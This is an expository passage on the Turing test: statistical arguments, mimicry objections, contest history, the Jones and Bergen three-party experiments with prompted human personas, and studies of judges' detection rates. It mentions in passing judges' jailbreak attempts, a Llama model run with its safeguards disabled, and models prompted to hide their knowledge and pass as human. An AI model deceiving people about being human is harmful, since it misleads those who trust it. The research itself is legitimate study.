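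Shieber compares the Turing test to an interactive proof to explain how a sample of conversations can tell us about a general capacity, though he doesn't claim that the test is such a proof in the strict mathematical sense. If someone throws 100 darts at random at a partly red board and 75 land on red, it is unlikely that less than half of the board is red. Three out of four darts landing on red would be very little evidence of this. For conversation, the board is the set of all possible sequences of remarks, and the red area is the part to which the machine would respond sensibly.

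Suppose a machine counts as having the capacity if it would respond sensibly to more than half of all possible sequences, and it passes the test if it does so in more than three quarters of k randomly chosen ones. Shieber shows that a machine without the capacity passes with probability below e<sup>−k/16</sup>. This is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000. (For 300 he gives 1 in 10<sup>10</sup>, but his formula gives about 1 in 140 million.) The exact thresholds hardly matter, as long as people score above the pass mark and machines without the capacity score below it.

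The arithmetic is simpler under a stricter rule, where a machine fails as soon as one judge catches it. If an unintelligent machine has a 0.7 chance of surviving each round and the rounds are independent, its chance of surviving n rounds is 0.7ⁿ, which is about 0.17 for 5 rounds, 0.03 for 10 and 0.0008 for 20. An intelligent machine with a 0.98 chance of surviving each round has about a 0.67 chance of surviving all 20. Surviving 20 rounds therefore gives a likelihood ratio of more than 800 in favour of intelligence, enough to raise the probability that the machine is intelligent from 10% to about 99%.

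Even if this arithmetic is right, it rules out only luck. We still need a premise to infer intelligence from a capacity for sensible conversation. Shieber thinks a capacity that doesn't depend on memorising an exponentially large table is enough to answer Block, but he says some other argument against the test might succeed.

### When judges share a blind spot

The calculation also assumes that the rounds are independent, and judges can easily violate this assumption. Suppose an unintelligent chatbot cannot follow a chain of reasoning with more than three steps, and all twenty judges spend their time on small talk. None of them tests this weakness, so if the chatbot passes the first round for that reason, it will pass the other nineteen too, without needing to be lucky each time.

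Suppose there is a 10% chance that the judges share a blind spot that lets the chatbot pass every round, and that otherwise it passes each round with probability two thirds, independently of the other rounds. Its chance of passing any one round is still 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.7, but its chance of passing all twenty rises from 0.0008 to about 0.1. Adding more judges of the same kind won't bring that chance below 0.1. Twenty passes would then raise our probability that a machine is intelligent from 10% to about 43%, rather than to 99%.

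Shieber's bound requires conversations drawn uniformly from the whole space of possible ones, but most people open with a greeting and go on to a small number of familiar topics. If all the test conversations come from one part of that space, passing even a thousand of them doesn't show how the machine would do in the rest.

Dependence between rounds can also help the judges. Shieber notes that they are free to design new tests in the light of earlier ones, which in theory could reduce errors dramatically. A judge who had read the first nineteen transcripts might notice that nobody had asked the chatbot to reason, and ask it to. The number of judges therefore matters less than whether they test for different things. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, proposes asking whether a system has consistently passed many tests with many judges. He distinguishes "credulous" judges, who have an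 ordinary conversation, from "incredulous" ones, experts who probe for what is missing. Adding more credulous judges does not make up for the lack of an expert.

An interactive proof convinces the verifier, Victoria, but a record of it need not convince anyone else, because she could have agreed the answers with the prover, Peter, beforehand. This also limits what a passed test can show, since a chatbot's makers can arrange a "cooked demo", a conversation restricted to topics that they know it handles well. People who only read the transcript can't tell that the judge avoided other topics, so they have to trust whoever ran the test, as readers of scientific papers do.

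Tests that run at the same time may also be weaker evidence than they seem. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once by passing each judge's messages to the other. Both judges are conversing with an intelligent being, so both may pass a program that only forwards text. Block's chess player Jones used the same trick on the grandmasters.

### Machines that people build to imitate

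An unintelligent machine may pass by accident, through luck or narrow questioning. It may also pass because its makers designed or trained it to produce the signs that judges look for. Philosophers have discussed this second possibility most carefully for consciousness, meaning whether a system feels anything.

In their mimicry argument (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober argue that a robot which talks like a conscious person may be a mimic, like a hoverfly. A hoverfly has yellow and black stripes because birds have learnt to avoid wasps, which have similar stripes. The stripes are a good sign of a sting in a wasp but not in a hoverfly, because we can explain the hoverfly's stripes without supposing that it has anything in common with a wasp except its appearance. Similarly, if a robot has its humanlike features because people associate them with consciousness, those features alone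 give us no good reason to think it conscious.

This leads them to treat robots and aliens differently. They think that if we met aliens who had built cities and spaceships, we should presume that the aliens were conscious, since it would be strange if humans were the only species of this kind with experiences. The aliens would not have developed their behaviour by copying ours. Rapaport, by contrast, applies the Turing test to computers, animals and extraterrestrials.

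The argument does not show that mimics lack what they appear to have. Biologists long believed that the viceroy butterfly was a harmless imitation of the monarch, which tastes unpleasant to birds. In 1991 David Ritland and Lincoln Brower reported that birds also dislike the taste of the viceroy, even though its resemblance to the monarch had been poor evidence of this.

Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews describe a related difficulty, which they call the gaming problem. Researchers who want to know whether an animal feels pain look for behavioural markers. For instance, hermit crabs that receive small electric shocks in their shells leave a poor shell more readily than a good one, which suggests that they weigh the shock against the value of the shell. The crabs did not learn this behaviour from human writing about pain. A language model, however, has learnt from a vast amount of human writing,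 including descriptions of how people behave when they are hurt and what convinces others that they are. It can reproduce the markers from that text without intending to deceive anyone.

By both arguments, imitation lowers the likelihood ratio because it raises the pass rate of systems that lack the property. How far the arguments apply to intelligence depends on the sign being tested. A system can write "that hurts" without feeling pain, just as Ryle's hypocrite can pretend to have a motive, but it cannot keep proving new theorems merely by sounding like a mathematician.

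Imitation may be a way of acquiring intelligence. Evaluating the position helps a program continue a chess commentary as a grandmaster would, so a program trained to imitate such commentary might learn to play chess. A system that learnt to do something by copying people may therefore still really be able to do it. There is less reason to think that imitating expressions of feeling would produce feelings, because it is much less clear why a system would need to have a feeling to predict how people describe it.

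The two arguments therefore apply fully to some of the evidence that judges use, and hardly at all to the rest. Typing mistakes, slang, hesitation and stories about school are all easy to imitate and have little to do with intelligence, even in people. Solving an unfamiliar problem is harder to imitate and is better evidence of intelligence. An imitation game combines both sorts of evidence into a single verdict on who is human, so we can't tell from a win rate how much of a machine's success came from its reasoning and how much from copying habits such as typing mistakes. The game may also reward a machine for hiding its intelligence, as Turing's imagined machine does when it deliberately gets its sums wrong.

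### The case from broad behaviour

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues answered yes. The group, which includes two philosophers, uses *general* intelligence to mean a broad range of abilities at roughly human level, which is more than the minimal sense in which every pupil in a class is intelligent.

They assume that people have general intelligence, though in different degrees and forms. Children, ordinary adults and Einstein all have it but are good at different things. They compare real and imaginary cases, including aliens and oracles, instead of stipulating a definition. They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too. On this view, it would be unfair to reject a model for failing at something that many people also fail at.

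Imitation tests are only a small part of their evidence. They mention that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human more often than they took real people for humans. They also note that models have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped leading mathematicians prove theorems, solved problems from PhD examinations and suggested scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed. Johnson, in an account for the University of California, describes how they sort such evidence into tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the expert tier requires achievements such as olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that general intelligence does not require the third,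 which few humans reach.

The paper also answers some standard objections. Critics say language models only handle words, but the models can help researchers decide which experiment to run next in biology or materials science. Critics also say the models have no goals of their own and act only when a user asks them to. The paper accepts this but replies that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. It also criticises sceptics who change the standard each time a machine meets it, and calls this a dogma.

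This is a much better argument than an appeal to any single passed test, because each kind of success has a different explanation that doesn't require intelligence. Mimicry could explain a convincing chat, and memorisation could explain a good examination result, but neither easily explains a new theorem. Suppose the chat has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, as in the 80% row of the table, and three other kinds of success have a ratio of 3 each. If they are independent, the combined ratio is about 30, which raises a probability of 10% to about 77%. They are unlikely to be fully independent, since they all depend on the same training text, so the true ratio would be lower. Most of the evidence would still come from the achievements that are hardest to imitate, and the imitation game would add almost nothing.

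Critics replied quickly, including in a letter to *Nature* titled *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) finds some faults in the argument but objects more to the question, and criticises the article for moving from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same thing. Human-level intelligence involves many different abilities, so a model might have it in one sense and lack it in another. This is a reasonable objection to the headline, but it doesn't cast doubt on the individual achievements, and someone who accepts it could still ask which of the abilities a given model has.

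*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), another letter to *Nature*, makes an objection close to Stalker's. Vannacci thinks the article is wrong to treat people and language models alike, as black boxes whose outputs can be compared. We don't fully understand how human minds work, and we formed our concept of intelligence by studying them. But we built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. He argues that this already explains their behaviour, so we don't need intelligence to explain it. To establish general intelligence in a machine, we would need evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

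Nobody seriously proposes that other people are mimicking intelligence, whereas with a language model somebody has to rule this out. But no physical machine, however intelligent, could meet a demand for behaviour that no mechanism explains. The same is presumably true of people, and we would not conclude from a complete explanation of the brain that nobody had ever been intelligent.

"Predicting the next piece of text" describes the model's task but leaves open how the model predicts well, which might be anything from repeating a memorised sentence to working through a calculation. Vannacci's letter therefore gives us a reason to examine how language models work, but not yet a reason to think they are unintelligent.

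## Have machines passed, and how?

Machines have now passed a standard version of Turing's three-party game. Before language models, no program came close under open questioning. Several did well in easier tests, usually by playing a character whose oddities excused their mistakes.

### Early contests

Kenneth Colby's program PARRY imitated a paranoid patient. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes a test of PARRY as perhaps the first controlled experiment modelled on Turing's game. Psychiatrists read transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients, and did no better than chance at picking out the program. But paranoid patients often ignore questions or change the subject, so PARRY's failures to understand looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum, who had written ELIZA, responded with a parody "program" that simulated a patient who never replied. It would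 run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

The first public contest was the Loebner Prize, held at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass an open test, so they restricted each witness to a single topic and told the judges not to use "trickery or guile". Ten members of the public questioned six programs and two humans for about seven minutes each. Each judge then ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people.

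On average the judges ranked both humans above every program, but five of the ten judged the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, to be human. The Computer Museum's *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (1992) presented the day as historic for computers. Three judges mistook a woman for a machine when she discussed Shakespeare, her chosen topic, at least one of them because she knew too much about him.

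Shieber, who was a referee that day, thought the contest had no clear purpose and that its rules spoiled the result. Weintraub had entered his program under the topic "whimsical conversation", which is a style rather than a subject, so any irrelevant answer could count as whimsy. Shieber asked him how he would have recognised it as a program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish, which the rules forbade, to see whether the program repeated it later. The scoring was also flawed. The organisers had told the judges that at least two witnesses were human, and equipment failures left exactly two, so a judge who mistook one of them for a machine had to call a machine human to reach two.

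In June 2014, the organisers of an event at the Royal Society in London announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing 33% of its judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. They had set the pass mark at 30%, the figure people often take from Turing's forecast. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, so judges could attribute gaps in its knowledge to his age and its odd English to his nationality. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had bet that a machine would pass by 2029, talked to the program, found it lacking and did not claim his winnings.

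### Language models in the two-party game

In the online game "Human or Not?", more than 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games, but in only 60% of those where the partner was a machine. It also cites a two-party test in which judges took GPT-4, with its best prompt, for a human 49.7% of the time. The same judges took real humans for human 66% of the time, so GPT-4 still fell short of a person.

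In a later two-party test, judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations and the newer GPT-4o in 77%. The three-party game is harder for a machine because the judge can compare it directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is human. When other researchers ran the three-party game with older language models, judges correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

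### The three-party experiments

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reported much better results for newer models. Jones and Bergen released the study in 2025, and the journal PNAS published it in May 2026. Their participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

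Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as witness, in random order. The judge chatted with a human and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Judges never learnt whether they had been right. For each judge, the software picked one machine at random from each of four groups. It also delayed the machines' messages according to their length, so that fast replies would not give the machines away. The two studies produced 1,023 usable games, with a typical conversation of eight messages.

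The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B and a version of ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were each tested with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also supplied facts that a participant would know, such as the rules, recent news and the current psychology courses. The persona prompt added a human character and style for the model to adopt.

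Win rates, the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human, were as follows:

| Machine | Students | Online workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69.2% | 75.5% | 72.8% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56.3% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 27.7% | 42.1% | 35.5% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23.3% |
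| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21.6% |

ELIZA served as a check on whether the judges could detect a weak machine. If they had been guessing, every machine would have won about half its games. They caught ELIZA more than three times out of four, so they were paying attention and the game gave them enough information to catch a weak machine. This check is modest, because judges who can spot a keyword program from the 1960s may still miss subtler signs.

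Because five minutes is short for a conversation, Jones and Bergen ran a third study with fifteen-minute games. Another 205 online workers played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, using the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. LLaMa and ELIZA both did about ten percentage points worse than they had with online workers in the five-minute games, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The extra time did not enable judges to pick out the language models.

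### How the machines won

The persona prompt told the model to act as a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts on seven models. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Since the model was the same under both prompts, the improvement cannot have come from greater knowledge or better reasoning.

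The judges mostly did not test for those things. They made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, like the chess problems and sums Turing imagined.

Judges who asked about human experiences or the weather were among the least accurate, perhaps because the models had learnt from a great deal of writing about these subjects. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as an order to ignore everything it had been told. Few judges tried either, and it is unclear whether these methods improved accuracy or more accurate judges happened to use them.

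Judges most often based their verdicts on the witness's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%), by their own account. Some pointed to a typing mistake, and others said they could just tell. Judges were most often right when they had noticed how a witness handled questions, for instance by always answering with another question, or that a witness didn't know something. One judge correctly chose a witness as the human for not knowing something any AI should know. Turing had predicted that a machine would have to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to pass, but a modern chatbot has to hide its knowledge of nearly every subject.

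Even ELIZA's wins came partly from what people now expect of machines. Some judges judged it human because it seemed sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. People in 1966 had no polite, helpful chatbots to compare it with.

GPT-4.5 apparently needed both conversational skill and the right style to pass. It could already converse well, but it lost most of its games until someone told it what sort of person to be. Slang would not have saved a machine that lost track of the conversation. Jones and Bergen also accept that style mattered but deny that it can be the whole explanation, because a winning machine has to seem more human than the real person in the other window. Their argument is not very strong, because if judges decide by style, a machine with the right style can beat a real person who writes stiffly.

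Jones and Bergen think a pass counts even if the machine needed instructions, because every program depends on instructions that people wrote. A chatbot with no prompt would fail trivially by revealing that it was a machine. A company could also train the persona into the model, leaving no visible prompt to object to. They concede that the models could not work out how to seem human on their own, even when told that this was the goal. But Jones told UC San Diego that it is relatively easy to prompt such models to be indistinguishable from humans.

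The human witnesses had no such coaching. Jones and Bergen suggest that the witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who used slang. That experiment would help to show how much of the 73% came from the model and how much from the persona.

### Three pass criteria, one set of results

Whether a machine passed depends on the pass criterion. People have used at least three with results like these:

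- Judges are right at most 70% of the time, as in Turing's forecast.
- The machine's win rate is not significantly below 50%, so the judges have not shown that they can tell it from a person.
- The machine's win rate is significantly above 50%, so judges pick it more often than the real human.

The table shows which groups of judges each machine satisfied in the five-minute games.

| Machine | Judges right at most 70% | Not significantly below 50% | Significantly above 50% |
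|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | both | both | both |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | both | both | workers only |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | workers only | workers only | neither |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | workers only | workers only | neither |
| ELIZA | neither | neither | neither |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | neither | neither | neither |

GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt passes however we score it, and ELIZA and GPT-4o fail. For the systems in between, the result depends on the scoring rule and on who was judging.

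GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt met Turing's forecast, even though judges could tell it from a human better than chance. Across both groups, they were right in 91 of its 141 games, or 64.5%, which is within the forecast's 70% limit. If the machine were indistinguishable from a human, judges would do that well less than once in a thousand experiments. The students alone were right 72.3% of the time, significantly better than chance and just over the limit. The 70% rule is lenient enough that even ELIZA came close to meeting it with the online workers, who were right about it 72.6% of the time.

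The second criterion comes closest to the idea of indistinguishability, but it treats a failure to find a difference as if it showed that there was none. A machine that wins 40% of its games passes if it plays only 10, because that result is not significantly below 50%, but fails if it plays 1,000. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt passed in this way, winning 42% of its 76 games against online workers, which were too few to rule out a true rate of 50%. Jones and Bergen recognise the problem and answer it partly with ELIZA's poor results, which show that the experiment could detect a large difference, though it might still have missed a small one.

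The third criterion avoids this problem because it requires positive evidence, but a machine can meet it and still be distinguishable from a human. If judges choose GPT-4.5 over the human 73% of the time, a judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ too, and that if two humans played each other, one might regularly seem more human than the other. They conclude that the game measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, or fails to fit the judge's idea of an AI. That seems right, and it explains how a machine can seem more human than a person. It also means that, as a test of whether anyone can tell the difference, a win rate above 50% is no better a pass than one of exactly 50%.

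Turing most likely intended a criterion different from these, which compares the machine with a man pretending to be a woman. The experiments had no human impersonators, so they cannot show whether GPT-4.5 would have met it.

### Was it the real test?

Rapaport thinks the question of whether language models have passed "the" Turing test is badly formed, because there are only various tests that resemble Turing's. In his view, models have passed with credulous judges but not with incredulous, expert ones. He lists 18 things an incredulous judge might require, including making plans, acting without a prompt, remembering earlier conversations, learning from experience and caring about the truth. He compiled the list in January 2026 and warned that some of it might already be out of date, because models were improving almost daily. Some of it is, since AI agents now routinely plan and carry out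 long tasks.

One objection is that Turing wanted average judges who were not experts on machines. Rapaport answers that the expertise he has in mind is about intelligence, not computers, and that credulous judges may make the test too easy.

The more serious problem is that Rapaport has his incredulous expert compare the machine with an "ideally" intelligent human who has most or all of the features on the list, whereas Turing's judge compares it with an ordinary person. Many people would fail by Rapaport's standard. Some of the features would also be hard to detect by typing questions. A judge can find out whether a witness says false things, but it is harder to tell whether the witness cares about the truth. An expert who uses such a list is examining the machine's intelligence directly rather than running an imitation test, though direct examination may well be a better idea.

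The same game could be played with judges who are harder to fool. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct verdicts, letting them practise with feedback, and running games of an hour or more. In their existing data, judges who said they knew a lot about language models were no more accurate than the rest, so knowledge alone may not help. But reading about chatbots is different from breaking them for a living, and the success of jailbreaks suggests that a trained judge would do better.

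The best-known demand for a longer test comes from a bet. In 2002 Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules:

1. A committee of three people, one for each side and one neutral, chooses three judges and three human witnesses whom the judges do not know.
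2. Each judge interviews the machine and all three humans by text for two hours each. That makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial.
3. Any witness may invent a life story.
4. Each judge says whether each witness is human or machine, and ranks all four from least to most human.
5. The machine passes if at least two judges call it human *and* its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three humans.

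Two hours is far longer than anything Jones and Bergen tried, and a machine would have to stay consistent about its invented life throughout. The rules do not require expert judges, although the committee could choose them. The design's weakness is that it has only three judges. If each judge independently has a one in three chance of taking a certain machine for a human, at least two of the three will do so in 7 trials out of 27, or about 26%. A fairly unconvincing machine could therefore meet that condition by luck, though it would also have to do well in the rankings. A machine that was truly indistinguishable from the humans would often rank below two of them, because its rank would depend on chance. A session must include at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the machine has to pass.

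The bet still appears to be open. Nothing published so far has met its terms. In 2014, Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the bet to forecasters on the website Metaculus, who give Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. In answer to a separate question, Metaculus forecasters expect a machine to first pass a long, adversarial test with well-informed judges in about May 2029.

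### Imitating one particular person

In the usual imitation game, a machine can pose as any human. In the Personal Imitation Game, which Wellyanto and colleagues proposed in 2026, it must impersonate someone the judge knows. The judge chats for up to ten minutes with the "target", who behaves naturally, and an impersonator, who tries to pass for the target. The three discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid personal questions unrelated to the problem, because asking what the target gave the judge for a birthday, for example, would reveal the impersonator at once.

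Judges found the imitation test difficult even without a machine. In 30 rounds among groups of friends, they picked the right person 17 times, which is not significantly better than guessing.

The researchers then built a system to imitate one of themselves. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, already an old model, with no extra training. Its prompt contained a personality profile of the man, notes on his writing style, and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the system also retrieved relevant passages from 434,085 messages he sent or received over about ten years. Twenty of his friends and colleagues acted as judges or rival impersonators without knowing that a machine was involved.

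In ten rounds the system took the man's place while a friend also tried to imitate him, and judges chose the system seven times. In twenty more rounds it played against the man himself, and judges chose correctly thirteen times. Neither result differs significantly from chance, as Wellyanto and colleagues stress. If judges could identify him 65% of the time, the experiment would need about 85 rounds to have a good chance of detecting it. With one man, one system and 30 rounds, the experiment shows that the method works but provides little evidence of how good such imitations are. The man also had to keep up two conversations at once in the later rounds, which may have made him less like himself.

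The judges' comments about the system are more informative. It had learnt his habits but overdid them, with too many emojis and the same greeting three times. It used a favourite phrase early in the chat, when he would have kept it for the end. One judge insulted it and became suspicious when it didn't argue back. Another correctly chose the man because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been on a trip together. The system had seen the same exchange but did not mention the trip. A stranger would have noticed hardly any of this. When asked afterwards, six of the twenty participants said they had suspected that one of the players was an AI, though the question itself may have prompted the suspicion.

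This game also had a human impersonator to compare with the machine, which the larger experiments lacked. In the all-human rounds, people fooled the judge 13 times out of 30 (43%). The system fooled the man's friends 7 times out of 20 (35%). By the criterion Turing probably had in mind, the system did slightly worse than a person doing the same job, but the samples are so small, and the people involved so different, that the true order could easily be the reverse.

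## How much does the verdict depend on the judges and the design?

GPT-4.5 with its basic prompt met Turing's forecast when online workers judged it and just missed it when students did. Such results are evaluator-dependent, which means they can change with the judge even when the machine stays the same. To find out how much a result depends on the machine, we have to treat the judge as a measuring instrument and check how often it errs and in which direction.

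A judge can mistake a human for a machine or a machine for a human. In the three-party game these mistakes always occur together, because a judge who picks the machine as the human has also rejected the real human. In the two-party game either mistake can occur without the other, so a judge can do very well on one measure and still be useless at telling humans from machines.

The Hungarian news site Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) describes an experiment at Université Paris Cité in which seven language models acted as judges. Each could ask a hidden witness up to ten questions. The witness was either one of 20 volunteers or another model. The judges called nearly every witness human, so they correctly identified the human in 123 of 140 tests (88%) but the machine in only 3 of 98, a figure the Russian business site Инк also reports. The models dated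 from about the spring of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Combining the two error rates

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) measured both error rates in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models in six tasks, then ran 72,191 tests in which 1,916 human and 10 AI judges decided where the answers came from. In most tests, a judge saw one answer or conversation and said whether a human or a machine had produced it.

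They combine the two error rates into a single score, which they call imitation detectability:

detectability = ½ [p(H|H) + p(M|M)]

Here p(H|H) is the share of human answers that judges call human, and p(M|M) is the share of machine answers they call machine. A judge who makes no mistakes scores 1, and one who guesses scores 0.5. In the conversation task, judges recognised 66% of the humans and 47% of the machines, so the score is ½ (0.66 + 0.47) = 0.565, or about 0.57.

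If these judges assess 100 humans and 100 machines, they will call 66 of the humans and 53 of the machines human. Only 66 of those 119 witnesses, or 55%, are really human. A "human" verdict therefore raises the chance that a witness is human from 50% to only 55%, so we learn very little from it about any one witness.

The score corrects for judges who favour one answer. The Paris models get ½ (0.88 + 0.03), or about 0.45, which is slightly worse than tossing a coin. But a score near 0.5 does not by itself show that the machine imitates well, because judges who call everyone human or who aren't paying attention also score 0.5. For the language tasks, Zhang and colleagues could rule out both explanations, because their judges called close to half of the answers human and usually caught deliberately bad ones, such as a caption made of one repeated word.

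The 2025 manuscript of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the rates for each task. The last column shows how well simple trained classifiers did at the same job.

| Task | Humans recognised | Machines recognised | Detectability, human judges | Detectability, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a caption for a picture | 67% | 46% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Giving a one-word association | 58% | 47% | 0.53 | much better than human judges |
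| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Naming the main colour in a picture | 55% | 61% | 0.58 | worse than human judges |
| Naming three objects in a picture | 53% | 63% | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Moving the eyes over a picture | 63% | 50% | 0.57 | 0.80 |

Human judges tell machines from humans nearly equally well in every task, but the kind of mistakes they make varies by task. They accepted 54% of the machines' captions as human but only 37% of the machines' lists of objects. The pass rate alone would therefore misleadingly suggest that machines are much better at imitating people's captions than their lists.

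The eye-movement result is also less impressive than it seems. People apparently have little idea what normal eye movements look like, so a machine needs no great skill to fool them. When the researchers laid the same eye movements over different pictures as a check, judges still did no better than chance. When the "eyes" stayed fixed on one random point, judges caught it 82% of the time.

These averages mix old programs with newer ones. When a single model, GPT-4o, performed all six tasks, its detectability ranged from 0.44 to 0.56. The lowest figure was for naming objects, where judges were wrong more often than right.

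### Passing as human and doing the task well

How well a model performed a task had little to do with how human it seemed. The evidence comes mainly from captioning, where standard scores measure how closely a machine's caption matches captions written by people. The model GIT scored higher than BLIP, but BLIP fooled the judges more often. Other pairs of models had different scores but were equally hard to detect. The study compared only nine captioning models, too few to show that the link is equally weak in every kind of task.

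A machine can imitate people well and still be wrong about what a picture shows. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a picture in which a dog is almost hidden. If people take the dog for a wolf, a good imitator will also say "wolf". A machine can also describe a picture correctly but miss what people find striking about it.

### Which judges do better?

Zhang and colleagues gave the language tasks to 33 AI experts, who recognised more of the machines than other judges did but no more of the humans. Judges' gender and education made no significant difference. Telling judges that half of the answers came from humans did not help, and a round of practice with feedback improved their results, but not statistically significantly.

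Familiarity with AI mattered more when judges listened to speech. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded short spoken dialogues between 28 people and nine voice systems, and mixed them with dialogues between two people in an online game. The 397 players made 2,968 judgements. Those most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, and those least familiar 64.2%. By contrast, Jones and Bergen found that judges who said they knew a lot about language models did no better than the rest. These studies measured familiarity by asking the judges, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may never have tried to tell one from a person.

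The speech experiment also shows how much a text-only channel, such as Turing's teleprinter, helps a machine. Players took the voice systems, which date from 2025, for human in 7% to 31% of dialogues, depending on the system. They judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems did nearly as well as people on logic and on remembering what had been said, but their rhythm was too regular, they showed little emotion and they agreed with everything too enthusiastically.

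In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, conversations had up to 24 messages, and judges became only slightly more accurate as the length increased. Some conversations went up to 48 messages, and in those the leading language models became easier to detect. Detectability also varied by topic. It was 0.60 for conversations about technology and 0.53 for those about music.

A machine's conversational partner can also change its result. BlenderBot, an older chatbot, passed as human 67% of the time when talking to another AI but only 49% of the time when talking to a person. A plausible reason is that judges can compare the machine with the person when they see both. Two people talking to each other passed only 64% of the time.

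### Asking questions or reading transcripts

The judges in those conversation tests only read what others had written. When Zhang and colleagues let judges question a human and a machine live, the judges identified GPT-3.5-Turbo every time, even when the human was trying to sound like a machine.

The judges' perfect record does not necessarily show that live questioning is a powerful method. The model sometimes announced that it was an AI program and could not answer a question about politics, and the lengths and timing of its replies differed from those of people typing on phones. The researchers repeated the test with Llama-3-70B after disabling its safeguards. Over 188 trials, the 28 judges made some mistakes, though they improved as conversations went on. Much of the difference between 100% and an ordinary result therefore came from the choice of model and its safety training, which has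 nothing to do with how well a model reasons.

An older experiment compared questioners and readers more directly. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) showed 109 students a set of 500 transcripts from an earlier two-party test by Jones and Bergen. The original questioners had judged these witnesses correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 48.6% for the students. The most successful version of GPT-4 had passed in 50.9% of the live games, but the students judged it human 78% of the time. They judged real people human only 58.2% of the time.

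Some of that gap may come from differences between the judges rather than from the effect of reading. The original judges had found the game through social media and presumably wanted to play, whereas the students took part for course credit. Still, the students caught ELIZA 85% of the time, so they were not simply careless. A reader cannot follow up on a suspicious answer or see how long the witness took to reply.

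Students were less accurate with longer transcripts. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the original judges ended games early once a witness gave itself away, so short transcripts contained the best clues. If so, the length of a conversation depended partly on how easy the witness was to identify, and we can't conclude that reading more makes people less accurate.

### Why trained and prompted AI judges differ

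The evidence about AI judges looks contradictory. In most of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, simple AI judges easily outperformed human judges. In the Paris experiment, AI judges caught almost no machines. The nine models that Li and colleagues tested on speech were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people.

The judges' results differed because of how researchers made them. Most of the judges that did well were trained classifiers. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to turn each caption or sentence into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. They then gave a program thousands of these lists, each labelled "human" or "machine", and the program used the labels to find the boundary that best separated the two groups. A classifier trained this way can use a slight preference for certain words that no reader would notice.

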